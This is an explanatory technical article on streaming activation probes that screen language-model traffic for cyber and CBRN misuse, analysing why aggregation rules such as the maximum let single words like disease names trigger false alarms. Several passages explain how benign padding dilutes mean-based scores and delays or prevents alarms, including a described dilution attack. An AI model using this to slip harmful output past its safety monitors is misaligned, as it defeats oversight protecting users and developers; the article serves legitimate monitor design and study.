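# False alarms from single words in streaming safety probes on language model activations

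## How a streaming probe turns activations into an alarm

A streaming safety probe is a small classifier that monitors a large language model while the model processes a request or writes a reply. For each new piece of text, it converts the model's internal numbers, called activations, into a score for how harmful the text looks, and raises an alarm if the score gets too high. Developers use these probes against misuse, mainly requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has put probes into user-facing versions of its Gemini model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a safeguard in which a probe screens all traffic. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation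 probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring.

Harmless text can set these probes off when it contains an alarming word. Biologists and chemists use much of the same vocabulary as someone who wants a weapon, and in many designs a few high scores are enough to flag a whole conversation. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that these false alarms persist even when the training data include plenty of benign text from the same fields, and attributed them partly to how probes combine their scores.

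### From text to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for that token, called an activation. The layers mix in information from earlier tokens, so the same word has different activations in a history lesson and in a set of instructions. Later tokens don't affect a token's activations, so a probe can score each token as soon as the model has processed it.

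The simplest probe is linear. It has one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant:

z = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant called the bias. The product w · h is the sum of each number in the activation times its weight. Adding b gives the logit, z. The function 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 means 50%, 2 means about 88% and −4 means about 2%. Training on labelled examples adjusts w and b but leaves the language model unchanged.

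Designs differ in which activations they use. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) joins the activations from all layers into one long list. The Iris Cyber Probe, which the AI company Reflection AI built for its Beam model, takes the 5,120 numbers entering a single layer and passes them through a small network with a memory of earlier tokens. The probe has about 350,000 adjustable parameters (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*), far fewer than a language model has.

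Developers use probes mainly because they require little extra computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only added work is the probe's arithmetic. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe on every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per number. Cunningham and colleagues put this at 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377 thousand operations per token. A separate classifier that is a small language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues found their best probes comparable in accuracy to Gemini 2.5 Flash working as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger saving, about six orders of magnitude, compared with medium-sized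 language model monitors.

Counting operations somewhat understates a probe's overhead, because a live service also has to move the activations and wait for the scores. Alfano and colleagues measured this overhead on a system that held back every token until its score had arrived. With 64 simultaneous users, a probe that shared a processor with the model cut output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but this required a fifth processor in addition to the four that ran the model. Even the shared-processor result compares well with using a second language model as a filter. Screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet, according to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham,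 Peng and colleagues, 2025).

### From a score to an action

Each time the model processes a token, the probe computes a logit from the activation. Logits can jump sharply between neighbouring tokens, so many systems smooth them, for instance by averaging each one with the logits just before it. An aggregation rule then combines the smoothed logit with those of earlier tokens, and the software compares the result with a threshold. Developers usually choose the threshold from test data, based on how many false alarms they can accept, rather than leaving it at 0.

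The response to a score above the threshold depends on the system. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), an open-source library that attaches probes to the software that runs language models, lets a probe return one of the signals continue, flag or abort for each token. A probe can run inline, so that generation waits for its result and an abort stops the reply. It can also run alongside generation, where it causes no delay but can only report. On vLLM, a widely used serving engine, even an inline abort lets through at least one more token after the one that triggered the alarm, because the engine schedules a full step before it checks for cancelled requests. Instead of stopping the reply, a system can refuse, steer the model towards a safer answer, or send the exchange to a stronger classifier, as Anthropic's system does.

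Alfano and colleagues show the whole process on one harmful request. Over 19 consecutive tokens the score climbs from near zero, and the system flags the session at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold. Acting at the first crossing is the obvious thing for a live monitor to do, since waiting would let the harmful text out. It also settles what kind of aggregation the monitor performs. Write s₁, s₂, … for the scores after any smoothing and τ for the threshold. An alarm occurs somewhere in a text of T tokens exactly when at least one score reaches τ, which is the same condition as

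max(s₁, …, s_T) ≥ τ

A monitor that acts the first time a score crosses the threshold is in effect using the maximum score over time, even if its designers never specified a maximum. Suppose five tokens score −4, −3, 2.5, −3.5 and −4, and the threshold is 1. The alarm sounds at the third token. The average of all five scores is −2.4, well below the threshold, but the alarm has already sounded before the last two low scores arrive. The highest score so far can rise but never fall, so each additional token is another chance for a false alarm.

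A monitor that smooths its scores still takes the maximum of the smoothed scores. If the monitor in the example averaged each score with the one before it, the highest value would be −0.25 and there would be no alarm. To avoid the maximum altogether, a monitor has to wait for the end of the text and judge it as a whole, so it can no longer interrupt anything.

### One label for many decisions

Training data are seldom labeled token by token. Each example is usually a whole exchange, a user's request together with the model's reply, with a single label of harmful or benign. But the probe has to produce a usable score at every token, before the rest of the exchange exists. He and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between training and inference, and it causes many of the false alarms from single words.

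Cunningham and colleagues explain the difficulty with two exchanges that open with the same harmless passage, after which one turns harmful and the other doesn't. If training copied each exchange's label onto all of its tokens, the shared opening would be labeled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. The probe would do best by giving the whole opening a 50% probability of being harmful, although nothing in it is. A live monitor using this probe would be close to raising an alarm during ordinary text.

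They address this by weighting the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, towards the tokens with the highest scores. In the harmful exchange, the opening can then keep its low score with almost no penalty, because the weight falls on the part that looks harmful. In the benign exchange, the weight falls on the most suspicious tokens, and training lowers their scores. They justify this severity on the grounds that, in streaming, "a single flag blocks all subsequent content". He and colleagues note that the weighting acts as a form of maximum. Alfano and colleagues describe the extreme case, where the loss depends only on the highest token score in each labelled passage. One high-scoring token is then enough to keep the loss low on a harmful passage, however low the other tokens score.

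A maximum can appear in the training loss, the alarm rule, or both. The running-average probe of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues uses one only in the alarm rule. They trained the probe on the unweighted average of each prompt's token activations, then scored new prompts by the highest value that a running average of the token scores reached. They chose this score because a plain average over a long prompt diluted a short dangerous passage with harmless text, and the probe that used a plain average performed worse than the smallest language model classifier in their comparison. Kramár and colleagues also tested probes that use a soft weighting of tokens during training and switch to a strict maximum afterward. Changing only the training loss therefore does not remove the maximum from the alarm rule.

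### Measuring alarms

Two rates describe how a monitor performs at a given threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign texts that it flags, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful texts that it catches. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a TPR means little without its FPR. Researchers often report the TPR at 1% FPR. They set the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of the benign test texts, then measure the share of harmful ones it catches.

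A single point of this kind can be noisy, and many papers also summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR as the threshold varies. The AUROC is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Its drawback here is that FPRs below 1% take up only a hundredth of the horizontal axis, while nine tenths of the axis covers FPRs above 10%, which few services could tolerate.

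Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore used log-space AUROC, which covers false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic axis, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. The same detector can score very differently on AUROC and log-space AUROC. He and colleagues' probe for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, reached an AUROC of 98.21% and a log-space AUROC of 82.15% on their biology test sets. Alfano and colleagues use a third variant, the area up to a 10% false positive rate on a linear axis, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5. Scores from different variants are not comparable.

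The false alarm rate also depends on what counts as one text. At one setting, the Iris Cyber Probe flagged 0.80% of the labelled passages in entirely benign sessions, but 5.44% of the benign sessions themselves. The session rate is higher because a session's score is its maximum over time, so one flagged passage is enough to flag the whole session. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by session because a single false flag can interrupt hours of legitimate work.

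### When harm is rare

Even at an FPR of 1%, false alarms can far outnumber true ones on real traffic. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with a TPR of 80% catches 80 of them. At a 1% FPR, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 benign exchanges, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

| FPR | False alarms | True alarms at 80% TPR | Share of alarms that are real |
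|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 80 | 7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 80 | 44% |

The table overstates how many harmful exchanges a real monitor would catch in the lower rows, because it holds the TPR at 80% while the threshold rises. The figure of 100 in a million is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple. An 80% TPR at 1% FPR is realistic for a good current system. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that Claude Fable 5, when asked to assess its own conversations, flags 78% of those that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, at a 1% FPR. Their method is not a probe, and the 78% is measured against the classifier's labels.

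Developers account for the rarity of attacks when they choose a threshold. Kramár and colleagues count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Hard negatives are benign texts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened, and a false alarm on one of these counts less than half as much as a missed attack. This weighting is reasonable for a service as a whole, but the resulting false alarms fall on security staff, scientists and students, the people most likely to use an alarming word innocently. The FPR among them can be much higher, even when it is low on general traffic.

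The consequences of an alarm also depend on what it triggers. In Anthropic's probe-based system, an alarm sends the exchange to a second classifier. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to that classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

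## Rules for combining token scores

Work on safety probes mainly uses seven aggregation rules: the mean, the last token, two weighted means and three kinds of maximum. In the formulas below, z₁, z₂, …, z_T are the logits of a text with T tokens.

### The mean and the last token

The simplest rule gives every token the same weight:

mean score = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_T) / T

Taking the mean of the token scores includes every part of the text, so one odd token has little effect. With a linear probe, averaging the logits gives the same result as averaging the activations and scoring that average once, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues do in training. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages token scores instead, which also shows how much each token contributed. But a harmful passage barely changes the mean if the rest of the text is long.

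The last-token rule ignores every logit but the final one:

last-token score = z_T

A probe that reads only the final token's activation can still use earlier context, because that activation also carries information from earlier tokens. Training also takes little compute, because each text supplies only one activation. However, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of probes on forecasting models, notes that context reaches each activation in compressed form, so combining positions can recover information that no single position retains.

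Harmless text around an unsafe passage makes the loss worse. *LongGuard* (2026) examines guard models, which are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe, and measures the share of the deciding token's attention that goes to the unsafe passage. That share shrank as the harmless text grew longer. When the added text repeated the unsafe passage instead, the share was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so the harmless text caused the drop, not the length itself. Guard models are not probes, but a last-token probe also depends on information reaching one position.

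Comparisons between mean and last-token probes disagree. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tested whether probes can recognise conversations where a mistake could do serious harm, and found that last-token probes did consistently poorly. In *attention probes*, an article from the open-source AI research group EleutherAI, mean probes beat last-token probes on one collection of text classification datasets and lost to them on another. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues improved their last-token probe by appending a question asking whether the input contained harmful biological information, and reading the activation at the end of the question. This worked about as well as their running-average probe, but the model has to process the extra text.

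### Weighted means

A softmax-weighted mean gives high-scoring tokens more weight:

softmax score = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + a_Tz_T

a_t = e^(z_t/φ) / (e^(z₁/φ) + … + e^(z_T/φ))

The weights a₁ to a_T add up to 1, and the temperature φ controls how unequal they are. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues describe the rule as lying between the mean and the maximum. A very high temperature makes the weights almost equal, which gives the mean, while a temperature near 0 puts all the weight on the highest token. Their probe uses a temperature of 5, so a token with a logit of 6 gets about 7 times the weight of a token with a logit of −4. At a temperature of 1, it would get about 22,000 times the weight.

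Softmax pooling is meant to give a suspicious passage more weight without discarding the rest of the text, but in practice the weights can become too unequal. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), which trained probes to classify short stories, found that softmax pooling often concentrated the weight on a single token, although plain averaging also did poorly. Cunningham and colleagues use softmax weighting differently, applying it to the training loss rather than to the scores.

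An attention-weighted mean separates how much a token counts from what it contributes. The probe learns two lists of numbers, a query q and a value vector v:

attention score = a₁(v · h₁) + a₂(v · h₂) + … + a_T(v · h_T)

a_t = e^(q · h_t) / (e^(q · h₁) + … + e^(q · h_T))

Softmax weighting automatically gives a token with a high logit a high weight, but an attention probe can give an alarming word a high value and a low weight. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* shows this in a text that mentions a "jammer". The probe gave that word a high value, but it gave the largest weights to "research" and "purposes", which had low values, and classified the text as low-stakes.

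The separation doesn't always help. The same probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and changed its classification when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Attention lets a probe discount a keyword in the right context, but only if the probe has learned when to do so.

Many attention probes have several query and value pairs, called heads, and add up their outputs. EleutherAI found that probes with eight heads mostly beat mean probes, while probes with one head had mixed results. Its version also learns to give more weight to early or late positions, and the last-token rule is the extreme case in which the last token gets all the weight. Like softmax weights, attention weights add up to 1, so a lot of benign text can take weight away from a harmful passage.

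### Maxima

The hard maximum keeps only the highest logit:

maximum score = max(z₁, z₂, …, z_T)

No amount of benign text can lower this score, but one token is enough to raise it.

The order of operations matters for a maximum, unlike for a mean. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the highest value of each number in the activation across all tokens, then classifies the resulting vector. That vector can contain numbers from different tokens, so its score generally differs from the highest token score. The study still describes the same trade-off, in which a maximum strengthens signals that appear in few tokens but is more sensitive to outliers than a mean. On its three tasks, the last token worked best for recognising environmental content, and the maximum for social and governance content.

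Kramár and colleagues introduced MultiMax, which takes a separate maximum for each head. A small neural network first transforms each activation h_t into a vector y_t. Each of the H heads then has its own value vector, v₁ to v_H:

MultiMax score = max_t(v₁ · y_t) + max_t(v₂ · y_t) + … + max_t(v_H · y_t)

The notation max_t means the highest value over all tokens. Different heads can take their maxima from different tokens, so the score can combine evidence from distant parts of a text. But one word can also supply the maximum for every head, or a single very high value can outweigh the other heads. A long benign text also gives each head many tokens that could produce a high value.

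The maximum of rolling means averages the logits over every run of M consecutive tokens, then takes the highest average:

rolling score = max_t[(z_(t−M+1) + … + z_t) / M]

Averaging token scores within a window keeps text outside the window from diluting a harmful passage, and it reduces the effect of a single high score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* uses a window of 40 tokens, and the SWiM probe of Cunningham and colleagues averages over 16 during training. The right length depends on the passages a developer wants to catch, because a harmful passage much shorter than the window is still diluted. A run of benign high scores that fills the window is not diluted at all.

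Kramár and colleagues combine this rule with attention. Their probe has ten heads by default and takes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window. A single token can still dominate a window's average if its attention weight is large enough.

### Three texts scored by hand

Three invented texts show how much the choice of rule matters. Each has 160 tokens, and most tokens have a background logit of −4.

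- Text A is benign, with one token at +6.
- Text B is benign, with 12 consecutive tokens at +6.
- Text C is harmful, with 80 consecutive tokens at +2.

Text A represents a keyword that affects only its own score. Text B represents a keyword that also affects later activations, so the words after it score highly too. Text C represents a long harmful passage with no single striking word.

Text A's mean score is (159 × −4 + 6) / 160, or about −3.94. Its highest-scoring 16-token window contains the high token and 15 background tokens, so its rolling score is (6 + 15 × −4) / 16 = −3.375. Text B's highest-scoring window contains all 12 high tokens and four background tokens, so its rolling score is (12 × 6 + 4 × −4) / 16 = 3.5. The other scores follow from the same arithmetic.

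| Rule | A (benign) | B (benign) | C (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.94 | −3.25 | −1 |
| Softmax-weighted mean, φ = 5 | −3.56 | −0.25 | 0.61 |
| Softmax-weighted mean, φ = 1 | 5.93 | 5.99 | 1.99 |
| Hard maximum | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Maximum of 16-token rolling means | −3.375 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Maximum of 40-token rolling means | −3.75 | −1 | 2 |

Under the hard maximum, no threshold catches the harmful text C without also flagging the benign texts A and B, because C's highest token score is 2 and both benign texts reach 6. Softmax weighting at a temperature of 1 has the same problem, because nearly all the weight falls on the highest-scoring tokens.

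Averaging over 16 tokens prevents the false alarm on A but not the one on B. A threshold of 1 now catches C without flagging A, but B scores higher than C and still sets off the alarm. Even ten of B's 12 high tokens in a row would be enough, since they would give it a rolling score of 2.25.

A window of 40 tokens would separate B from C. But it would also give a harmful passage of 12 tokens at +6 the same score as B, so any threshold that does not flag B would miss that passage. Because these rules use only the logits, no choice of window or weighting can distinguish a harmful text from a benign one with identical logits.

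The table leaves out the last-token, attention and MultiMax rules. The last-token score is −4 for all three texts if each ends with a background token. Attention and MultiMax scores depend on the probe's learned vectors, so they can't be calculated from the logits alone, although MultiMax with one head is a hard maximum over that head's values.

### Why developers moved towards the maximum

The plain mean puts the three texts in the right order, and any threshold between −3.25 and −1 would separate them. It does so only because half of text C is harmful. Each of the 80 harmful tokens scores 6 above the background, so if the same passage appears in a text of T tokens, the mean is

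−4 + (80 × 6) / T

At 160 tokens this is −1. Beyond 640 tokens it falls below the mean of text B, and beyond 7,680 tokens it falls below that of text A. The harmful passage hasn't changed, but the benign text around it has diluted its score. Softmax weighting at a temperature of 5 has the same problem. Adding 80 benign tokens to text C lowers its softmax score from 0.61 to −0.26, slightly below that of B. A lower temperature reduces dilution, but the table shows that it also brings the rule closer to taking the maximum, which is prone to false alarms from keywords.

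Real inputs can be far longer than these examples. Kramár and colleagues built test prompts by placing harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of computer code. They built benign prompts in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Their linear mean probe missed 99.13% of the long attacks, and an attention probe trained on short texts missed 87.88%. The attention probe raised no false alarms on the long benign prompts, so its errors were the opposite of the "overtriggering" that they blame for its trouble on long texts. A MultiMax probe missed only 0.4% of the attacks but raised more false alarms.

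Training on long texts also solved most of the problem. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.34% of the long attacks with the original rule. But the activations of prompts with up to a million tokens didn't fit in the memory of the training hardware, and the extra data transfers made training 22 times as expensive. Changing the rule let Kramár and colleagues keep training on short texts.

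An automated search led to a similar design. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to improve an attention probe. The search target included errors on long texts. Early on, the search produced a version of MultiMax with a learned weight for each head. The best later version uses both the highest and the lowest value across the text, so strong evidence in either direction can affect the score.

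Attackers can also exploit dilution. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes an attack that appends harmless sentences until the mean harm score falls below the detector's original threshold, and finds that a softmax-weighted mean withstands it.

The case for the maximum is much weaker when the evidence is spread through a text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, the attention, softmax and mean probes did best overall, ahead of the hard maximum and the maximum of rolling means. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the maximum-based rules missed context needed to judge how much was at stake. Length probably matters too, because a mean includes much less benign text when the example is short. The average example in these datasets is about 300 tokens long, according to He and colleagues, whose exchanges about CBRN weapons average about 3,000.

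### Scoring text as it arrives

A monitor can calculate all seven rules on the text so far without scoring old tokens again. The classification by He and colleagues is therefore stricter than the computation requires. They say that mean, softmax and attention probes need the complete exchange, and treat only the rolling-means probe and SWiM as suitable for streaming.

For a mean, the monitor stores the sum of the logits and the number of tokens. A hard maximum needs only the highest logit so far, and MultiMax needs one such value per head. A rolling mean needs the last M logits and the highest window score. Weighted means look harder, because every new token changes all the earlier weights. But the new token changes only the total by which the rule divides them, so a running numerator and denominator are enough, as Alfano and colleagues point out. Kramár and colleagues write the update for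 one attention head as

new score = old score + β × (v · h − old score)

where h is the newest activation and β is its share of the total weight so far. The monitor stores two numbers per head, however long the text becomes. In practice, one of them is the logarithm of the total weight, since the total itself could grow too large for the computer to represent.

The harder problem is that a score for an unfinished text may not mean what it meant in training. Under the last-token rule, for example, a probe is trained only on tokens at the ends of texts. In a live stream, every token is briefly the last one, so a monitor that applies the rule at each step in effect takes a hard maximum over all tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested this kind of switch on several concepts and found that directions fitted at the last token lost accuracy when texts were classified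 by the maximum over all tokens. The study didn't fit directions to all token positions, so the loss reflects the mismatch between training and use and isn't evidence against token-level probes in general.

A running mean has a different problem because early tokens influence it heavily. Suppose a live monitor uses a running mean with a threshold of −2, which separates the three complete texts. If the high token in text A is among the first five, the running mean reaches −2 immediately and the alarm sounds. The same happens with text B if all 12 of its high tokens are among the first 60. The monitor can reliably avoid flagging these texts only if it waits for the rest of the text.

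Benign text before a harmful passage can delay the alarm or prevent it. If text C begins with its 80 benign tokens, the running mean reaches −2 only after 40 harmful tokens, when the model has already output half the harmful passage. If 800 benign tokens come first, the mean never reaches −2. A 16-token rolling mean with a threshold of 1 would raise an alarm after 14 harmful tokens in both cases.

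## Why the maximum lets one word decide

He et al. tested several probes on a novelist's request for help naming fictional diseases. The novelist wanted names that sounded believable without being too close to real ones, and worried that "Ebola-X" or "Neo-Ebola" would be too obvious. SWiM, a probe that averages logits over 16 tokens and is trained with a softmax-weighted loss, classified the request as harmful. It also misclassified a request from another writer, who was inventing variants of "brucellosis" such as "brucillex syndrome". He et al. attribute both errors to the disease names.

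One study compared each token's smoothed score with the highest scores of real attacks to see how individual tokens contributed. Its plots show, for each token, the share of attacks whose highest score is below that token's score. If the share is high, a monitor that lets the token pass will also miss many attacks.

Under the alarm rule, one high score is enough to trigger an alarm, but the rule doesn't explain why a disease name in a harmless request scores so highly. Part of the explanation follows from arithmetic, part is based on experiments, and part is still conjecture.

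### More tokens, more chances

The effect of length follows from the alarm rule alone. Suppose each token has a probability p of crossing the threshold by mistake, independently of the others. All T tokens stay below the threshold with probability (1 − p)^T, so

chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)^T

With p = 0.00001, or one mistake in 100,000 tokens, the chance of a false alarm is about 3% for a text of 3,000 tokens, the average length of a CBRN exchange in He and colleagues' data. It rises to 99.99% for 900,000 tokens, roughly the length of the long benign prompts that Kramár and colleagues built. Keeping the false positive rate at 1% would require a p of about 1 in 300,000 for the shorter texts and 1 in 90 million for the longer ones.

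In real text, a mistake at one token makes a mistake at the next more likely, because activations carry information from earlier tokens. If mistaken crossings come in runs of c tokens on average, the expected number of separate runs is pT/c, and the chance of at least one run is about 1 − e^(−pT/c). The table keeps p at 0.00001.

| Tokens in the text | Independent tokens | Runs of 10 | Runs of 100 |
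|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 900,000 | 99.99% | 59% | 8.6% |

Whatever the correlation, the chance of a false alarm is at most p × T, which is 3% for the shorter text. Independence is therefore close to the worst case for that text.

Mistakes also cluster in particular texts. Suppose 99% of texts never cause one, and the other 1%, perhaps those about infectious disease, have a p of 0.001. The average p is still 0.00001, but the overall false positive rate at 3,000 tokens is about 1% instead of 3%, and it stays there however long the texts become. Within the affected group, though, 95% of texts set off an alarm.

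Kramár and colleagues made their long benign prompts by adding code to requests from their short benign test set, so comparing the two sets roughly measures the effect of length. The false positive rate of one MultiMax probe rose from 1.12% to 82.14%, while that of the probe they finally selected, which also takes a maximum, rose only from 0.7% to 1.23%. If false alarms were independent events, a rate of one per 520,000 tokens would be enough to produce the first probe's 82.14%. The added code may differ from the short training texts in ways other than length, so length may not account for the whole increase.

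Length can't explain the novelist's false alarm. The request has 75 tokens by the count of He and colleagues, so at a p of 0.00001 the chance of an alarm would be below 0.1%. The disease name must be far more likely to cross the threshold than an average token.

### What training rewards

A probe learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the loss. The usual loss for a score s is −ln σ(s) for a harmful text and −ln(1 − σ(s)) for a benign one, where σ(s) is the score converted to a probability. The slope of this loss with respect to s is σ(s) − y, where y is 1 for harmful texts and 0 for benign ones.

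Under a hard maximum, s is the logit of the highest-scoring token, m. A small change to any other logit leaves the loss unchanged, so

∂L/∂z_m = σ(z_m) − y

∂L/∂z_t = 0 for every other token

Since z_m = w · h_m + b, a training step of size η replaces the weights w with

w + η(y − σ(z_m))h_m

A training step on a harmful example adds a little of the highest-scoring token's activation to the probe's weights, so every token with a similar activation then scores higher, in any text. A step on a benign example subtracts a little of that example's highest-scoring token's activation.

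Suppose a word has the same activation wherever it occurs, and is the highest-scoring token in 90 harmful training examples and 10 benign ones. The training steps that raise its score balance those that lower it when 90(1 − σ) = 10σ, which gives a probability of 0.9 and a logit of about 2.2. This probability is correct for the training set. But attacks are rare in live traffic, so nearly everyone who uses the word there is innocent, and a monitor with a logit threshold of 1 flags them all. Because of the high score, harmful examples that contain the word already have a low loss, and their other tokens receive no gradient, so the probe learns little else from them.

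SWiM spreads the credit more widely, but not by much. Let s₁ to s_n be the window scores of a text with n windows, and ℓ₁ to ℓ_n the losses that each would have on its own. Cunningham and colleagues train on

L = a₁ℓ₁ + a₂ℓ₂ + … + a_nℓ_n

where a₁ to a_n are the softmax weights of the window scores at a temperature φ of 1. Changing one window score alters both its own loss and the weights, so the slope has two parts:

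∂L/∂s_t = a_t(σ(s_t) − y) + (a_t/φ)(ℓ_t − L)

The first part is the ordinary slope multiplied by the window's weight. The second moves weight away from windows whose loss is above the weighted average and towards those below it.

The table applies these formulas to a text with three windows. Each entry is the push that a training step gives to a window's score, and a plus sign means the push is upwards.

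| Window score | Hard maximum, harmful text | Hard maximum, benign text | SWiM loss, harmful text | SWiM loss, benign text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.119 | −0.881 | +0.171 | −0.928 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.001 | +0.090 |
| −4 | 0 | 0 | −0.006 | +0.004 |

In the harmful text, the top window receives almost all of the upward push. If training treated the weights as constants, only the first part of the slope would remain, and the top window would still receive 63% of it. Each push falls equally on the 16 tokens in the window, so the words around an alarming term get the same push as the term itself. Over many examples, the probe learns whatever the top windows of harmful texts have in common.

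The concentration of credit is derived, but it is a conjecture that the common feature is vocabulary rather than some sign of what the user wants. The activations in a window could encode either.

### The case for the weighting

Cunningham and colleagues chose this loss partly to prevent false alarms, and the table supports much of their reasoning. A window that scores 2 gets a downward push of 0.928 in a benign text, more than five times the upward push it gets in a harmful one.

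The SWiM loss also protects harmless passages in harmful exchanges. If all three windows had equal weight, the harmless one at −4 would be pushed up by 0.327 in the harmful text, about eight times as much as the top window. The SWiM loss pushes the same window slightly down. This is why Cunningham and colleagues weight windows by their score and not by the score's distance from zero, which would give a confidently harmless opening a large weight and then penalise it.

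They describe the weight on such passages as negligible. This is true of a single window, but the weights across a long opening can add up. If 2,905 harmless windows score −4 and 80 others score 2, the harmless windows have only 8% of the weight but contribute about three quarters of the loss. Training can reduce this penalty by lowering their scores further, so it still moves the scores in the right direction.

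Experiments also support the loss. With every probe set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, attacks succeeded most often against a probe with neither smoothing nor weighting. Adding smoothing or weighting reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best. The combination also did better than a loss based on the highest probability so far, which Cunningham and colleagues say can be hard to train with because only one position receives a gradient.

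The probe may still flag the novelist. A benign example lowers the score of an alarming word only if it contains that word or something with a similar activation. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers they compared it with did.

They also reject the idea that their method, SWiM, pools predictions, since its weights apply to losses and not to scores. For the three windows in a harmful text, pooling the scores gives a loss of 0.160, while SWiM gives 0.203. He and colleagues nonetheless write that the mechanism "functions as a max pooling" over token positions. This is wrong about how SWiM makes predictions, because the probe still gives a separate score at every position. But it is a fair approximation of how SWiM assigns credit, and at very low temperatures the pooled loss and the SWiM loss both reduce to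 the loss of the top window.

### One label for a bag of tokens

Learning to score tokens from labels on whole exchanges is a case of multiple-instance learning. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018) describes the general problem as learning to classify single instances from bags of instances when only the bags have labels. Here each exchange is a bag, and its tokens are the instances.

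The standard assumption in multiple instance learning is that a bag is positive exactly when at least one of its instances is. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, describe the maximum as faithful to this assumption. The assumption suits their subject, sound detection, because a recording contains a siren if any moment of it does. It suits harm less well if each instance is a single token, because no token makes an exchange harmful by itself, and "Ebola" occurs in attacks and novels alike. The assumption is more reasonable if an instance is the whole text up to a given token, which an activation can in principle represent, because a harmful exchange must have become harmful by some point. The maximum is therefore much better suited to a probe that uses context than to one that mainly recognises words.

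Wang, Li and Metze trained networks on ten-second recordings whose labels listed the sounds but not their times. They then tested whether the networks could find 17 kinds of vehicle and warning sounds in one-second segments. The network trained with a maximum made the fewest false detections, 1,253, while the one trained with a mean made 3,758. It also found the fewest real sounds, 1,206 compared with 2,114 for the mean. They attribute this to the mean raising the score of every moment in a recording that contains the sound, including moments without it, while the maximum raises only one moment and neglects other occurrences.

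This is evidence that training with a maximum does not always make a detector oversensitive. But when the networks had to classify whole recordings, which is closer to flagging an exchange, the maximum produced 364 false detections, the most of the five rules, and the mean produced 285, the fewest. The two results conflict, and detecting sounds is only an analogy for detecting harmful intent.

The same experiment shows another way false alarms can arise. In recordings without the target sound, the attention network learned to put its weight on moments with low scores. High scores elsewhere had little effect on the loss, so training did not remove them. A monitor that takes the maximum would pick up those high scores. Something similar may have happened in the attention-trained probes of Kramár and colleagues, which flagged 3.28% of harmless multi-turn security conversations with attention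 weighting and 70.49% with a maximum for each head. They measured this difference, but the explanation for it given here comes from sound detection.

### What the activations can separate

The example of the word with 90 harmful and 10 benign uses assumed that its activation is the same in every text. If that were true, no change to the loss could help a linear probe. The difference between a word's logits in an attack and in a novelist's request is

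w · (h_attack − h_novel)

which is zero if the two activations are equal. A probe can tell the uses apart only if the activations differ in some direction that is consistent across texts. In practice they do differ, because they carry context. But they also carry the identity of the word and the topic of the conversation, and training rewards any direction that works on its examples.

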